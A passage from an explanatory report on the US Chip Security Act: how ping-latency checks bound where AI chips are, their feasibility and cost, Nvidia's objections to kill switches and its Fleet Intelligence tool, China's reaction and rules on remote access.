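The original bill was stricter in some ways. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill set a 180-day deadline for location checks. The Commerce and Defense departments would then have studied further features, such as protection against tampering or a way to slow a chip down, and could have required them within two years. Exporters would have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill covered data-centre chips but not consumer hardware.

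The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that its purpose is to verify "where chips are, not what they compute". An inspector could not learn from a location check whether the chips were training a model or answering queries. CSIS reports a similar objection from the bill's critics, that a chip in Singapore might be running work for an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

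### Where the bill stands

Supporters want to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July 2026 the Senate was preparing to add the bill to its version of the act, along with two other bills on chip exports (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had also approved a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

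Negotiators were still discussing the Chip Security Act in November, and Rehman expected the final text in December. On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this a "significant endorsement". The Chip Security Act had not become law by December 5.

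In its AI Action Plan, the White House also told officials to explore location verification, as CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* points out.

### How a delay becomes a distance

The usual proposal for a location signal is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, or "ping", and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so

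distance in km ≤ 300 × *t* ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after querying it. The chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

The method gives only a maximum distance, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. Even with a straight cable and no other delays, the round trip to a chip 100 kilometres away would take a millisecond, and the formula would give a limit of 150 kilometres. Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within all of their limits.

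An operator can delay a chip's reply, but that only enlarges the area where the chip could be. If a chip that used to answer in 2 milliseconds now takes 30, an inspector has a reason to visit, though the cause may just be a network fault.

CAIS Action Fund says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). For one server to set a limit that tight using the formula above, it would have to receive the reply in just over half a millisecond, so it would have to be fairly close to the chip. A worldwide system therefore needs many servers. According to Transformer, GPS would not be a good substitute because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

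### Feasibility and cost

The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged each method on whether its results could be verified, how accurate and secure it was, and how easily inspectors could repeat it. They concluded that ping-based checks and physical inspections were the most feasible. They found pings more robust than video inspections, inventory tools or asking owners to mail chips in, and expected them to cost less than physical inspections as the number of chips grew.

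CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. It expects this to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But it warns that the method has serious shortcomings that others have paid too little attention to.

Other estimates, which exclude the cost of the inspectors, suggest the technical part would be cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from a US think tank, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSIS gives a similar figure for the firmware update alone, then adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 trusted servers. Spread over a million chips, $12.5 million a year would be $12.50 per chip, compared with about $30,000 to buy an H100.

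Inspectors would have many cases to check, because a chip can fail to reply without having been stolen. CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons. If a company owns 100,000 chips and keeps 2% of them switched off, those 2,000 chips will not reply. It would be hard to tell 50 stolen chips apart from them without a visit.

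Someone also has to keep track of where each chip should be. CSET proposes that one body be responsible for this, even after a chip has changed hands several times, and that an independent, government-certified organisation run the servers. A chipmaker that ran the system would have a conflict of interest, since it profits from sales that the system might expose as illegal. CSET would first let companies choose their own methods, and later have the government decide which to require.

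### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

Nvidia has objected most strongly to features that would let someone else turn off a chip. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's blog, Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (hidden ways into a system). Reber argued that any such control would eventually attract hackers and hostile governments, and added that GPUs are now used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

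Reber's technical argument is that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that a flaw in one does not bring down the whole system. A kill switch creates a single point of failure. The owner cannot remove one that is built into the hardware, and nobody can easily repair a flaw in it. Reber compared this to a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake of every car sold.

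The historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993. It protected messages from most people but let the authorities obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber argued that the mere existence of government access had made users distrust the system.

This argument applies directly to the off-switches and licences that some researchers have proposed for AI accelerators. Spreading thousands of switches across a chip would answer part of the argument, because attackers could no longer target a single circuit, but the body that issued the licences would remain a single target. Nvidia itself has also slowed its customers' hardware with its hash-rate limiter, although this affected only cryptocurrency mining and could not disable a card.

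Reporting a chip's location is different from controlling the chip. CAIS Action Fund replies that the software would be open about what it did and under the owner's control, and that it could not slow or disable the chip or read the models and data on it. The group also quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip's operation depend on its location.

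Reber had already accepted part of this reply, writing in the post that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". CAIS Action Fund quotes this sentence against Nvidia but leaves out the word "optional". Software that the law requires would not be optional, so Nvidia could consistently support optional features and oppose mandatory ones. But that would be an objection to compulsion, and it wouldn't show that location software is a backdoor.

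Letting owners turn the software off protects their rights, but it also gives inspectors the least information about the owners they most want to check. An inspector could treat a lack of data as a reason to visit, as in CSET's proposal.

### Infeasible, or already on sale?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 on different grounds. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

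In that article, published on November 12, 2026, Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the bill's technical measures in private conversations with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) gives the same account.

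Foster supports the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations, but the claim is plausible. CAIS Action Fund says that Nvidia has already described location software as "technically feasible to develop" and that working prototypes exist on H100s.

Less than three weeks later, on November 30, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use software of this kind, a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. They can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses server readings and communication delays.

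This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible when customers cooperate. It is weaker evidence that they work when customers don't, and the checks may still be "untested", as the industry association put it, against smugglers. Nvidia, which announced the tool in December 2025, said it would also continue to inspect customers' sites. It would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

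Congressman Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. According to Newsroom America, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect. Nvidia's argument against kill switches would apply much more clearly to that bill than to the Act.

### Reactions in China

China's government objected to tracking features before any US law required them. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. CSIS reports that the regulators cited claims by American experts that the chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors.

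A year later, the Chinese embassy in Washington criticised the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains and told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", according to Chow. The complaint concerned export controls in general, so the summons over the H20 is better evidence of how Chinese officials view tracking.

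CSIS worries that other buyers may react similarly. It compares AI chips with the American F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of concerns about US control through its software. CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite effect on sales. It argues that officials will have less reason to block exports to whole regions if they can see where chips end up.

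### Rules about use

No government appears to have required accelerators to verify the workloads they run. Existing rules about how chips are used mostly apply to buyers and cloud companies. US licences for exporting AI chips to China, for example, require sellers to identify the eventual users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

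Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department has also introduced rules on remote access to GPU servers. The rules particularly affect countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and Nvidia says it will follow them worldwide. Remote access matters because a company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in another country. A location check would not detect this, since the chip would be where it is supposed to be.

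CSIS wants cloud companies to monitor high-risk AI workloads as well as verify their customers, much as banks look for illicit payments. That would come closer to checking what the chips run, but it would rely on the cloud company rather than the chip. The Institute for Security and Technology considers even the existing rules very hard to enforce for chips inside China, since buyers can move the chips after import and use shell companies to hide who is using them.
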